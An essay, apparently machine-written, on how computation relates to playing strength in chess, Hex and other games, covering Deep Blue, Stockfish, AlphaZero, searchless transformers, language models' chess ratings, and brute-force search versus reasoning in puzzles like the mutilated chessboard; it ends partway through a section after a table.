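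Six games are too few to prove the forecast wrong, but it is probably too high. The gain per doubling tends to fall as programs get stronger, and a person can adapt to a machine in ways that a slower copy of the same program cannot. Kasparov told the designers in 1990 that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat most grandmasters but not him or Anatoly Karpov, because the best players could prepare for its particular weaknesses.

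### Hardware and software

Better software can raise a, so that the same computation gives a higher rating, and it can also change b. Hardware and software improved together over the history of computer chess, so their contributions are hard to separate.

Neil Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and computing power for programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The researchers attributed the remaining 12% to other factors, such as better algorithms. But later programs had better software as well as faster machines, so a regression on computing power counts some of the software gains as hardware gains. The 88% is therefore probably much too high as a measure of what hardware alone contributed.

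Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a cleaner test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), in which old and new programs would each run on both old and new machines. Hippke carried out part of it in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), using Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Good desktop processors had become about eight times as fast over the same period, and giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computation raised its rating by 189 points.

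The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a rating list that includes many programs, and 631 in the Stockfish team's tests of its own versions against each other. Hippke divided the 189 points gained from hardware by each figure and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress. However, both gaps appear to compare the versions on similar hardware, in which case they measure software progress alone. Total progress would then be the software gap plus the 189 points, and hardware's share would be 33% or 23%. Counting doublings gives a similar answer, with three from hardware and five from software. All of Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the shares could differ at longer time limits.

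Even a clean experiment would miss how faster computers helped to produce better software. In *Computer Chess Progress*, a forum discussion, one programmer claimed that software alone had added 750 points in 20 years and that the same algorithms could have run on the old machines. Another replied that Stockfish owed most of its strength to fine-tuning over huge numbers of very fast games, which nobody could have played on 20-year-old hardware.

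The software gains also changed how much computation and playing strength a ply represents. In a single search from the starting position, Stockfish 9 examined 208 million positions to reach a depth of 30 plies, and Stockfish 17 examined 6.3 million. Between depths 20 and 30, each further ply required Stockfish 17 to examine about 26% more positions, so doubling the number of positions added about three plies. Simon and Munakata estimated that a doubling added at most half a ply for Deep Blue. Stockfish reaches these depths by cutting off most lines early, and its plies cannot each be worth the 200 points that Thompson found for Belle.

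### Deep Blue's strength on smaller machines

Comparing Deep Blue with later programs can show how much computation better software saved, but the result depends heavily on how one measures the hardware. Yudkowsky put Deep Blue at about 2,700 Elo on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, and Deep Rybka 3, a program for ordinary computers, at 3,202 on 2.4 billion. By these figures, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher with about a fifth of the computing power.

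Both hardware figures are probably too low. Deep Blue's is close to IBM's 11.38 billion, which almost certainly leaves out the chess chips. Deep Rybka 3's matches the clock speed of its Intel processor, 2.4 billion ticks per second, but that processor had four cores. If each core carried out one instruction per tick, the total would be 9.6 billion instructions per second. Moravec estimated three trillion for Deep Blue, about 300 times as many. Yudkowsky's point that software had improved faster than hardware still holds after these corrections, and the reduction in computation is much larger than his figures suggest.

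Deep Junior, which drew a match with Kasparov in 2003, was nearly equal in strength to Deep Blue. Its computer ran at most about 15 billion instructions per second, while estimates for Deep Blue range from one to three trillion, so Deep Junior needed between 1/67 and 1/200 of the computation. One widely read version of this comparison contains a misplaced decimal point that gives Deep Junior 150 billion instructions per second, which makes this fraction ten times too large.

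*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) examined how old a computer could be and still run a modern program at Kasparov's level. Hippke slowed Stockfish 8 until its rating fell to 2850 and calculated that playing at this level would take 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 could execute 70 million. He assumed that an instruction did the same amount of work on old and new processors, and he gave the program the same memory at every speed, although he acknowledged that this might be unrealistic for very old machines.

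In 2021 Hippke replaced the instruction counts with measured speeds of Stockfish 8 on real computers, and moved the date to 1997. The date remains uncertain, partly because it depends on the thinking time. Interpolation from his results puts Stockfish 8 at a rating of 2850 when it examines about 83,000 positions per move. He lists a 1989 computer that could examine 1,000 positions per second. At three minutes per move it would examine 180,000, which is more than enough if the program could run in its memory.

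The number of positions a program must examine to reach a given rating does not depend on the age of the computer. At its average speed in the match, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, some 270,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs for a rating of 2850. IBM's figure for Kasparov was 540 positions in the same time. Deep Blue therefore examined 42 million times as many positions as Kasparov, while Stockfish 8 would need about 150 times as many. Better software removed nearly all of the difference. Stockfish 8 never played Kasparov, and computer rating lists may not line up with human ones. But at this level, doubling the number of positions adds about 130 rating points, so an error of 130 points in matching the scales would change the ratios for Stockfish 8 only by a factor of two.

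### Exchanging training for search

A program that learns uses computation in training and again each time it chooses a move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far one can replace the other. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. His programs used AlphaZero, a method that trains a neural network on games it plays against itself and combines the network with search.

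Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. He played the versions against each other and set perfect play at zero Elo. After an initial period in which training had little effect, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points, or 150 per doubling, until the programs reached perfect play. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, but the points gained per doubling stayed about the same.

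A program with twice the training compute of its opponent won roughly two thirds of the games. Jones noticed that a simple game gives the same result. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Each doubling of compute in this game adds 120 Elo points. Jones suggested that Hex might reduce to something similar, with each player picking the best of a pool of strategies, but on the evidence he had, he called the agreement no more than a coincidence.

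He then took programs trained for the 9 × 9 board and varied how many positions they searched per move, from 1 to 512. A program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Suppose program A has had 100 times as much training compute as program B, and B searches 450 positions per move. A should then match B by searching two, since 15 × 15 is 225. Counting only positions per move would give a ratio of 225 to one but leave out the difference in training, just as counting the positions Kasparov examined during a game leaves out his years of study.

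Jones had thought of computation during play as much "cheaper" than computation during training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation for the near-equal exchange was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. But a program is trained once and searches at every move. Multiplying the training by ten adds nine times the original training compute and removes 14/15 of the search compute. It therefore reduces total compute only if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times its original training compute on playing.

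In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar relationships between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned much larger games, fell well below the curve for Connect Four and Pentago. If the curve also applies to those larger games, networks up to 100 times as large would have played better for the same training compute, but it may not apply to games with so many more possible moves. A larger network also takes longer to assess each position, which matters when the program has a time limit.

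*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) restates these results as power laws. If a player's rating rises with the logarithm of compute, then its playing strength, measured as the ratio of its expected score to its opponent's, rises as a power of compute. At 120 points per doubling, a player with twice the compute of an otherwise equal opponent has twice the opponent's expected score. At 60 points per doubling, it needs four times the compute to reach that ratio.

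Training can replace search only until the search is down to one position, and extra search adds little strength when the search is very small or very large. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted Jones's data for one network with a curve whose slope changes along its length. A program that examines few positions may still do a lot of arithmetic. In that network, each position took about 4.1 million floating-point operations, so a search of 64 positions took about 260 million.

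### Whether the equal-performance ratio is constant

If two programs had the same b, the ratio of the computation they need for the same rating would be the same at every level:

C1 / C2 = 2^((a2 − a1)/b).

With equal time, Stockfish 17 was 165 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 14 in ten-second games and 164 points stronger in one-minute games. Although the Elo gap was nearly the same, version 14 needed about six times as much time to match version 17 in the short games and, by the developers' estimate, about 16 times as much in the longer ones. The developers extrapolated the second figure because version 17 was still 46 points ahead when version 14 had eight times as much time.

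The equal-performance ratio rose because version 14 gained less from extra time in the longer games. In the short games, eight times as much time moved it from 165 points behind to 18 ahead, a gain of 61 points per doubling. In the longer games it gained only 39 per doubling, so it needed more doublings to make up the same deficit. The Elo gap also depended on the opening positions. With a different set, it fell from 164 points to 72 in the one-minute games.

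Even a single program needs different amounts of computation to reach the same strength, depending on how the hardware divides the work. Stockfish's developers found that it had to search about twice as many positions on 64 parallel threads as on one thread to play equally well. The penalty shrank as they allowed more positions per game.

The rates for different games can be similar without measuring the same thing. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power added 246 points in Go and 242 in chess, but both figures include the software improvements that came with faster machines. Jones's 500 points for Hex apply to training compute under one fixed learning method. Playing strength in Hex also has a ceiling, since two programs that play perfectly will score equally even if one uses a thousand times as much computation. At that level, an equal-performance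 ratio has to compare the least computation each program needs to play perfectly.

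## Search and learned judgement in game-playing programs

A chess program can improve by examining more positions or by choosing better which ones to examine. In his 1950 paper, Shannon described a type of program for each approach. A Type A program examines every legal move to a fixed depth and then evaluates the positions it reaches. A Type B program follows only promising moves and stops each line when the position is calm enough to evaluate.

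Shannon expected a Type A program to be slow, because the number of positions multiplies with every ply, and weak, partly because it would stop searching at exactly the chosen depth, even halfway through an exchange of queens. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, the evaluation function puts White nine points ahead in a position that is about even.

A Type B program needs two extra functions. The first tests whether a position is stable, for example by checking whether a less valuable piece is attacking a more valuable one. Shannon suggested following each line until it reached a stable position, but for at least two moves and at most ten. The second function scores each move to decide whether it is worth exploring. Checks and captures score highly, and the required score rises further down the line, so the program explores fewer moves at each position.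 This function can discard the best move available if that move seems to give away a piece.

Programmers tried both types in the 1950s. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) lists a Type A program that searched four plies in 12 minutes on a six-by-six board, and a Type B program that searched four plies of full chess in eight minutes on a computer about four times as fast. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type B was more popular until the 1970s, when better hardware and algorithms made Type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to Type A but search some lines selectively, as Deep Blue did.

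### How AlphaZero chooses a move

In Shannon's scheme, a programmer writes the rules for choosing which moves to examine, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero learned how to choose them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described the program in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a single value v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The probabilities replace Shannon's function for selecting moves, and the value replaces his evaluation function.

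To choose a move, AlphaZero runs many simulations from the current position. At each step, it favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to high values in earlier simulations, and that have had few visits. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the average value of each move along the path. After the last simulation, AlphaZero can play the move with the most visits.

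In a simplified version of the selection rule, each move's score is its average value plus a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where p is the probability the network gives the move and N is the number of earlier visits. Suppose two moves have the same average value, but the network gives one a probability of 40% and the other 4%. Their bonuses are equal when the first move has had nine visits and the second has had none, because 0.40/10 = 0.04/1. The search therefore visits the first move about ten times as often, but it does not exclude the second. If the second move turns out to have a high value, the search visits it more often. A strict Type B program that had rejected the second move at first could not return to it.

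AlphaZero began training with random parameters and no knowledge of chess except the rules. It played games against itself, using the search to choose every move, and adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result of the game, and π is the share of visits that each move received in the search. The first term pushes v towards z, and the second pushes p towards π. The last term penalizes large network parameters, θ. In effect, the network learns to predict in one step what the search computed in many steps. Later searches then start from better predictions.

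### The match with Stockfish

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. In 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57% corresponds to a gap of only 52 Elo points because so many games were drawn. AlphaZero also won by large margins against a newer version of Stockfish and against one that used a strong opening book.

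AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. It still won the match, which puts the equal-performance ratio in positions above 10,000 to one. In shogi, or Japanese chess, AlphaZero won 46% of its games against the program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time. That is close to an even score, so the equal-performance ratio was about 40,000 to one.

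Comparing human players with programs requires counting positions over the same length of time. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat. A chart from Google DeepMind (2018) shows hundreds of moves searched per decision for a grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for the best conventional programs. But the machine figures match what the programs examined in one second. In three minutes, AlphaZero would have examined about 11 million positions and Stockfish about 11 billion. If the grandmaster's figure covers a few minutes of thought, the chart greatly understates the gap between person and machine.

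### Positions and operations

AlphaZero does far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish did. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, give the size of AlphaZero's network as 27.6 million parameters. The network is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same sets of parameters at each of the board's 64 squares. If each use of a parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, evaluating a position takes about

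27.6 million × 64 × 2 = 3.5 billion operations.

This is a slight overestimate, because the network uses some of its parameters only once per position, but it is plausible given the hardware. AlphaZero played on four of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, each with a peak speed of 92 trillion operations per second. At 60,000 positions per second, they could perform at most 6.1 billion operations per position.

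Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores. If each core carried out three billion instructions per second, the program used about 2,200 instructions per position.

| | AlphaZero | Stockfish | AlphaZero divided by Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 60,000 | 60 million | 1/1,000 |
| Operations per position | 3.5 billion | 2,200 | 1.6 million |
| Operations per second | 212 trillion | 132 billion | 1,600 |

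AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but performed about 1,600 times as many operations. Even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, it performed 160 times as many. Whether AlphaZero needed less computation than Stockfish therefore depends on whether computation is measured in positions or operations.

The ratio in operations is much less certain than the ratio in positions. A core can often carry out several instructions per clock cycle, which might reduce 1,600 to about 500. A TPU's operations are simple additions and multiplications of small numbers, whereas one processor instruction may do more work. Correcting for both differences probably would not bring the ratio below one. But giving both programs the same number of operations would not make the match fair, because Stockfish's design suited ordinary processors and it could not run on TPUs.

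### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked whether a network could play well with no tree search during the game. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network that most language models use, to predict the estimates. The largest network had 270 million parameters.

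The program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It cannot rely on memorized positions, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The researchers compared it with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. They also tested the networks of AlphaZero and Leela without search. The number of evaluations per move in the table is based on an assumed 30 legal moves.

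| Program | Network evaluations per move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1 | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | about 30 | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 1 | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, values only | about 30 | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 400 | 2858 | 99.6% |
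| Transformer with 270 million parameters | about 30 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | not comparable | 2711 | 99.8% |

Going from one evaluation to 400, about 8.6 doublings, added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. That is 80 and 66 points per doubling, close to what older programs gained from extra speed. Learned judgement raised the level at which the programs started, but they still gained a great deal from search.

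The transformer reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2299 would score about 3% against one rated 2895. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

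The transformer had particular trouble finishing games it was winning. Its input was only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. When several moves seemed certain to win, it might switch between winning plans without making progress. The researchers added a rule to discourage repetition. They also used Stockfish to choose among the top moves when all of them appeared to be winning, so the program depended on some search in these positions.

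Playing without a search tree also did not save computation. The transformer processes 79 symbols for each legal move, which takes about 43 billion operations at two per parameter per symbol. A typical choice among 30 moves therefore takes about 1.3 trillion operations. AlphaZero used about 1.4 trillion for its 400 evaluations, by the earlier estimate, and was 171 points stronger. Stockfish, which supplied the training data, needed only about 4.5 billion instructions for the same choice, assuming its core ran three billion per second. Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow to be practical. They wanted to find out how closely a network could approximate a search, and their best one did not fully match Stockfish.

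*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, presents networks designed specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela networks of similar size to their own play better with fewer operations. One of the Leela networks recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and found the only move that draws. A program that searches to a fixed depth can miss such a draw, because the stronger side remains ahead in material however deep it searches.

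### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A network that evaluates only the current position may still work out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in the part of Leela that assigns probabilities to moves. They switched off the tree search, so the network processed each position once, through 15 layers, but it still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

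The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should matter before the rook goes there.

They tested this by replacing part of Leela's internal activity. First, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and, at one square in one layer, substituted the activity from the altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer, at the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example), reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. For most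 other squares, the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a component that often carried information from the destination of the second move back to the destination of the first. Blocking this connection, one of about 1.5 million similar ones, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple model to predict the destination of the player's second move from Leela's internal activity. It was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a network with random parameters instead of Leela.

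This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical positions, but it does not show that Leela looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends strongly on the position.

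The network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped after each layer. Its rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 2268 after the last, and the final three layers accounted for more than 1,100 points of that gain. But in thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move and the final output did not. Many of these moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. When the researchers adjusted its internal activity to reduce its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

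Leela examined one position in each of these experiments, by the usual count. But it also computed something about later positions, and nobody knows how many positions that should count as. The same problem arises in counting what a human player recognises without describing it.

### Language models and reasoning models

General-purpose language models also play chess, although nobody designed them for it. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can use extra computation to consider possible moves. The website ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* tests many models at several reasoning settings and reports the average price of a game. These results are from mid-November 2026:

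| Model and setting | Rating | Games | Price per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 220 | 54 | $0.02 |
| GPT-5, medium | 1085 | 22 | $2.51 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 487 | 59 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 1430 | 39 | $3.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 328 | 20 | $0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 1866 | 27 | $1.27 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 103 | 20 | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 523 | 47 | at least $0.50 |
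| GPT-5.5, extra high | 501 | 55 | at least $4.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, no reasoning | 1643 | 118 | $0.04 |

Reasoning added about 870 to 1,540 points for three of these models. Some of the gain came from avoiding illegal moves. Without reasoning, 96.1% of GPT-5.1's first attempts were legal, which means about 1.6 illegal attempts in a 40-move game. With high reasoning, 99.7% were legal, which is about one illegal attempt every eight games. GPT-5.5 also gained from a little reasoning, but the extra-high setting cost roughly eight times as much as the low one with no clear improvement.

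GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct dates from 2023 and does no reasoning, yet it was rated above GPT-5.1 at the high setting for about one ninetieth of the price. This is probably because its training included many records of chess games, so it could continue a game from learned judgement alone. The highest-rated language model on the list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, reached 2243 at its medium setting, though after only 13 games. The prices are a rough guide to computation, because each company sets its own rates.

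Ratings for the same language model vary widely between tests. OpenAI's o3 was rated 1334 on ChessBench LLM. Chessdom reported an estimate of 1686 from a 2025 Kaggle competition that allowed no outside tools, while *LLM CHESS* (2025) put o3 at about 758 when it used little reasoning. Different opponents, settings and rules for illegal moves could contribute to the spread. Because the spread is so large, an equal-performance ratio for language models makes sense only within a single test.

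Training on chess can make up for a smaller model or less reasoning. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model until it approached the performance of much larger reasoning models. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a language model trained for chess reached a rating of 2630, estimated from games against Stockfish at different strengths. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer reached 2682 on the same test.

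*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a language model connected to one of Leela's networks. QUEEN explains its moves in words and reached an estimated rating of 2697, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But nearly all its strength came from Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Leela's network alone was rated 2987, while the language model without it was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

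### Whether past computation belongs in the ratio

DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs for about nine hours to generate AlphaZero's training games, or 45,000 TPU-hours. A match game of 60 moves used at most about 13, since AlphaZero had four TPUs and up to 3.25 hours to think. Spread over n such games, the average total per game is

45,000/n + 13 TPU-hours.

With training included, a single game takes 45,013 TPU-hours. Averaged over the 1,000 games of the Stockfish match, each game takes 58 TPU-hours, more than three quarters of which is training. Over a million games, the average falls to just over 13. A ratio that includes training therefore has to come with the number of games used in the average.

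The total also depends on how much earlier work one counts. AlphaZero reused settings that DeepMind had tuned for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, and the 45,000 TPU-hours don't include that tuning. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned from Stockfish 16. The network in Stockfish 16 learned from an earlier version of Stockfish, which relied on rules that people had devised. There is no natural place to stop counting, either for these programs or for a human player who learns from books and teachers.

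Whether AlphaZero prepared more than a human player also depends on whether we measure preparation in games or in hours. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It finished in nine hours because thousands of chips generated games at once.

Whether to include the computation used in training depends on the purpose of the ratio. Someone deciding whether to run a trained program for one more game can ignore it, because DeepMind has already done that computation and copies of the network do not repeat it. But someone comparing how much computation it takes to produce a player of a given strength has to include it, especially where training can replace search, as in Jones's Hex programs.

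Shannon described an extreme case, a machine with a dictionary listing the correct move for every possible chess position. It would play perfectly by looking up one entry per move, without searching. Someone would first have to work out the correct move for roughly 10^43 positions, but a count of positions examined during play would omit that work and make the machine seem to need less computation than any grandmaster. Real programs learn patterns instead of storing every answer, but they also do part of their computation before the game begins, and a rate measured while the program chooses a move leaves that part out.

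## How brute force differs from reasoning

A brute-force search generates candidate answers and checks them one by one. Reasoning can reach the same answer by using the structure of the problem to rule out whole classes of candidates at once. For example, a brute-force search for two positive even numbers that add up to 1,001 tries 2 + 999, 4 + 997 and so on, through 500 cases. A person who notices that two even numbers always have an even sum can rule out every pair without trying any, and the same argument works for an odd total with a million digits.

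Most real systems combine brute force and reasoning. Alpha-beta pruning is a small piece of reasoning inside a search, because it skips only replies that provably cannot affect the choice of move. SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true, try combinations of true and false values. Whenever they reach a contradiction, they record a general reason for it and then skip every other combination that would fail for the same reason. Learned judgement also reduces search, as in AlphaZero, but a low probability from its network does not prove that a move is bad.

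### The mutilated chessboard

A well-known puzzle shows how much more computation brute force can take than reasoning. The task is to remove two opposite corners from a chessboard and cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, which means the task is impossible.

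A search has to find this out case by case, while the colour argument is equally short for every board. On a 4 × 4 version of the board, a program that always fills the first uncovered square, trying a horizontal domino and then a vertical one, reaches 13 dead ends before exhausting the possibilities. A complete 8 × 8 board has 12,988,816 coverings, which gives some idea of how many partial coverings a search of the full-size puzzle would have to follow.

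*Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (Alekhnovich, 2004) proves that resolution proofs for this puzzle must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Resolution is a standard method that combines two logical statements, called clauses, into a third. For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". It proves a puzzle impossible by deriving a clause with no alternatives left. The bound matters in practice because the main technique in SAT solvers produces resolution proofs. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that the solver Kissat needed more than 65 million clauses for a 20 × 20 board.

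The bound applies to proofs that mention only the positions of individual dominoes. Researchers have found much shorter proofs by adding other ideas. Heule and other colleagues used symmetry. For example, two dominoes can fill a two-by-two square either upright or flat, and a proof needs to consider only one arrangement. They published results for boards up to 50 × 50. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes a solver that uses decision diagrams, which store many cases compactly. Methods based on such diagrams have handled 128 × 128 boards.

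Bryant and colleagues went further by introducing a running total. Each domino that crosses from one column into the next counts as +1 if its left half is on a white square and −1 if it is on a black one. If the missing corners are white, the first column has one more black square than white. Its vertical dominoes cover equal numbers of each, so the dominoes leaving it must total −1. Every complete column has equal numbers of both colours, so the total stays the same from one side to the other. But the last column is also short of a white square, so the dominoes entering it must total +1, which is a contradiction. The contradiction remains if the proof tracks only the total's remainder after division by 3, since −1 becomes 2 and +1 stays 1.

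With this running total, the proofs stayed below a million clauses for boards up to 140 × 140, and up to 384 × 384 once the researchers allowed repeated patterns to be defined once and reused. Kissat's proof for the 20 × 20 board was therefore at least 65 times as long as a proof by counting, and the ratio has no upper limit as boards get larger. Any figure for how much less computation reasoning takes than brute force here depends on the size of the board. The researchers also supplied the idea of the running total. Their programs wrote out and checked the short proofs but did not discover why short proofs exist.

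### Whether brute force counts as intelligence

The philosopher Ned Block took brute force to its limit in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His target was the view that a machine is intelligent if it is able to reply sensibly to whatever a person types. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a conversation of limited length, say an hour, people can type only a finite number of different things.
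2. In principle, then, a team could list every possible conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine could store the list. At each turn it would find a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and print the next line.
4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything, so it would have the ability that the view equates with intelligence.
5. But it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies would be that of the team.
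6. Intelligence therefore depends on how a system produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself.

One objection is that no such machine could exist. If a person has 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, 27 turns allow 10^81 different conversations, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. One could change the definition of intelligence to exclude machines whose storage or search grows exponentially. Block thought this conceded his point, because the new definition refers to what happens inside the machine.

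His answer counts against the definition if one shares the intuition in the fifth step. But it does not weaken the evidence that a conversation gives about real machines. No real machine can store enough conversations to pass a long and varied test, so one that passes must be using some of the structure of language and of the subjects discussed. Shannon's dictionary of chess positions would also be too large to store.

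In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus distinguished two processes in human chess play, using the example of a player thinking aloud. The player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and then worked through the moves that might win it, which he called "counting out". Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn, and that programs, which could only count out, would run into exponential growth in the number of possibilities.

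Later research on recognition in chess broadly supports Dreyfus's description of people. But it did not hold as a limit on machines in chess, where Deep Blue beat the world champion by counting out vastly more possibilities than any person could.

After his 1996 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov wrote, in an article quoted by TIME, that he had seen signs of intelligence, but "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind". He expected to stay ahead for a few more years but lost the following year. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock and wrote that judging a few moves correctly matters far more to human players than searching ever deeper.

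One of Kasparov's own experiments complicates that view. In 1998 he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess. A month later they played again, each using a computer to check his calculations, and drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. If so, a good part of his superiority over a leading grandmaster came from calculation, though ten games are weak evidence.

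Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, defended Deep Blue in the New York Times in May 1997. Some people were sure that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions per second, and McDermott asked how they knew. Players are not aware of doing so, but they are not aware of most of what their brains do. He doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue does, but he thought that whatever they do would look just as blind if someone programmed it into a computer. To deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess, he wrote, is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. He credited the machine with a little intelligence in one narrow area.

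McDermott was right that breaking a process into simple steps does not show that it is unintelligent, since every process can be broken down this way. But his argument does not settle how much a system uses the structure of its problem, which experiments can help to answer.

### Three tests

One test is to enlarge the problem. The cost of brute force usually multiplies with each step added, while the cost of an argument may hardly change. Bryant and colleagues give an example in which the same solver works with and without one piece of reasoning. The task is to colour an n × n board with n colours so that no two squares a queen's move apart share a colour. A row has n squares, which must all differ, so every colour has to appear in every row. The same holds for columns and long diagonals. SAT solvers cannot easily work this out, so the researchers derived it separately and added it to the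 formula. The solver then had to show that no colouring exists:

| Board | Solver alone | With the added facts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 5.7 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 570 |
| 9 × 9 | 801 seconds | 0.26 seconds | about 3,100 |
| 10 × 10 | over an hour | 12.5 seconds | over 288 |

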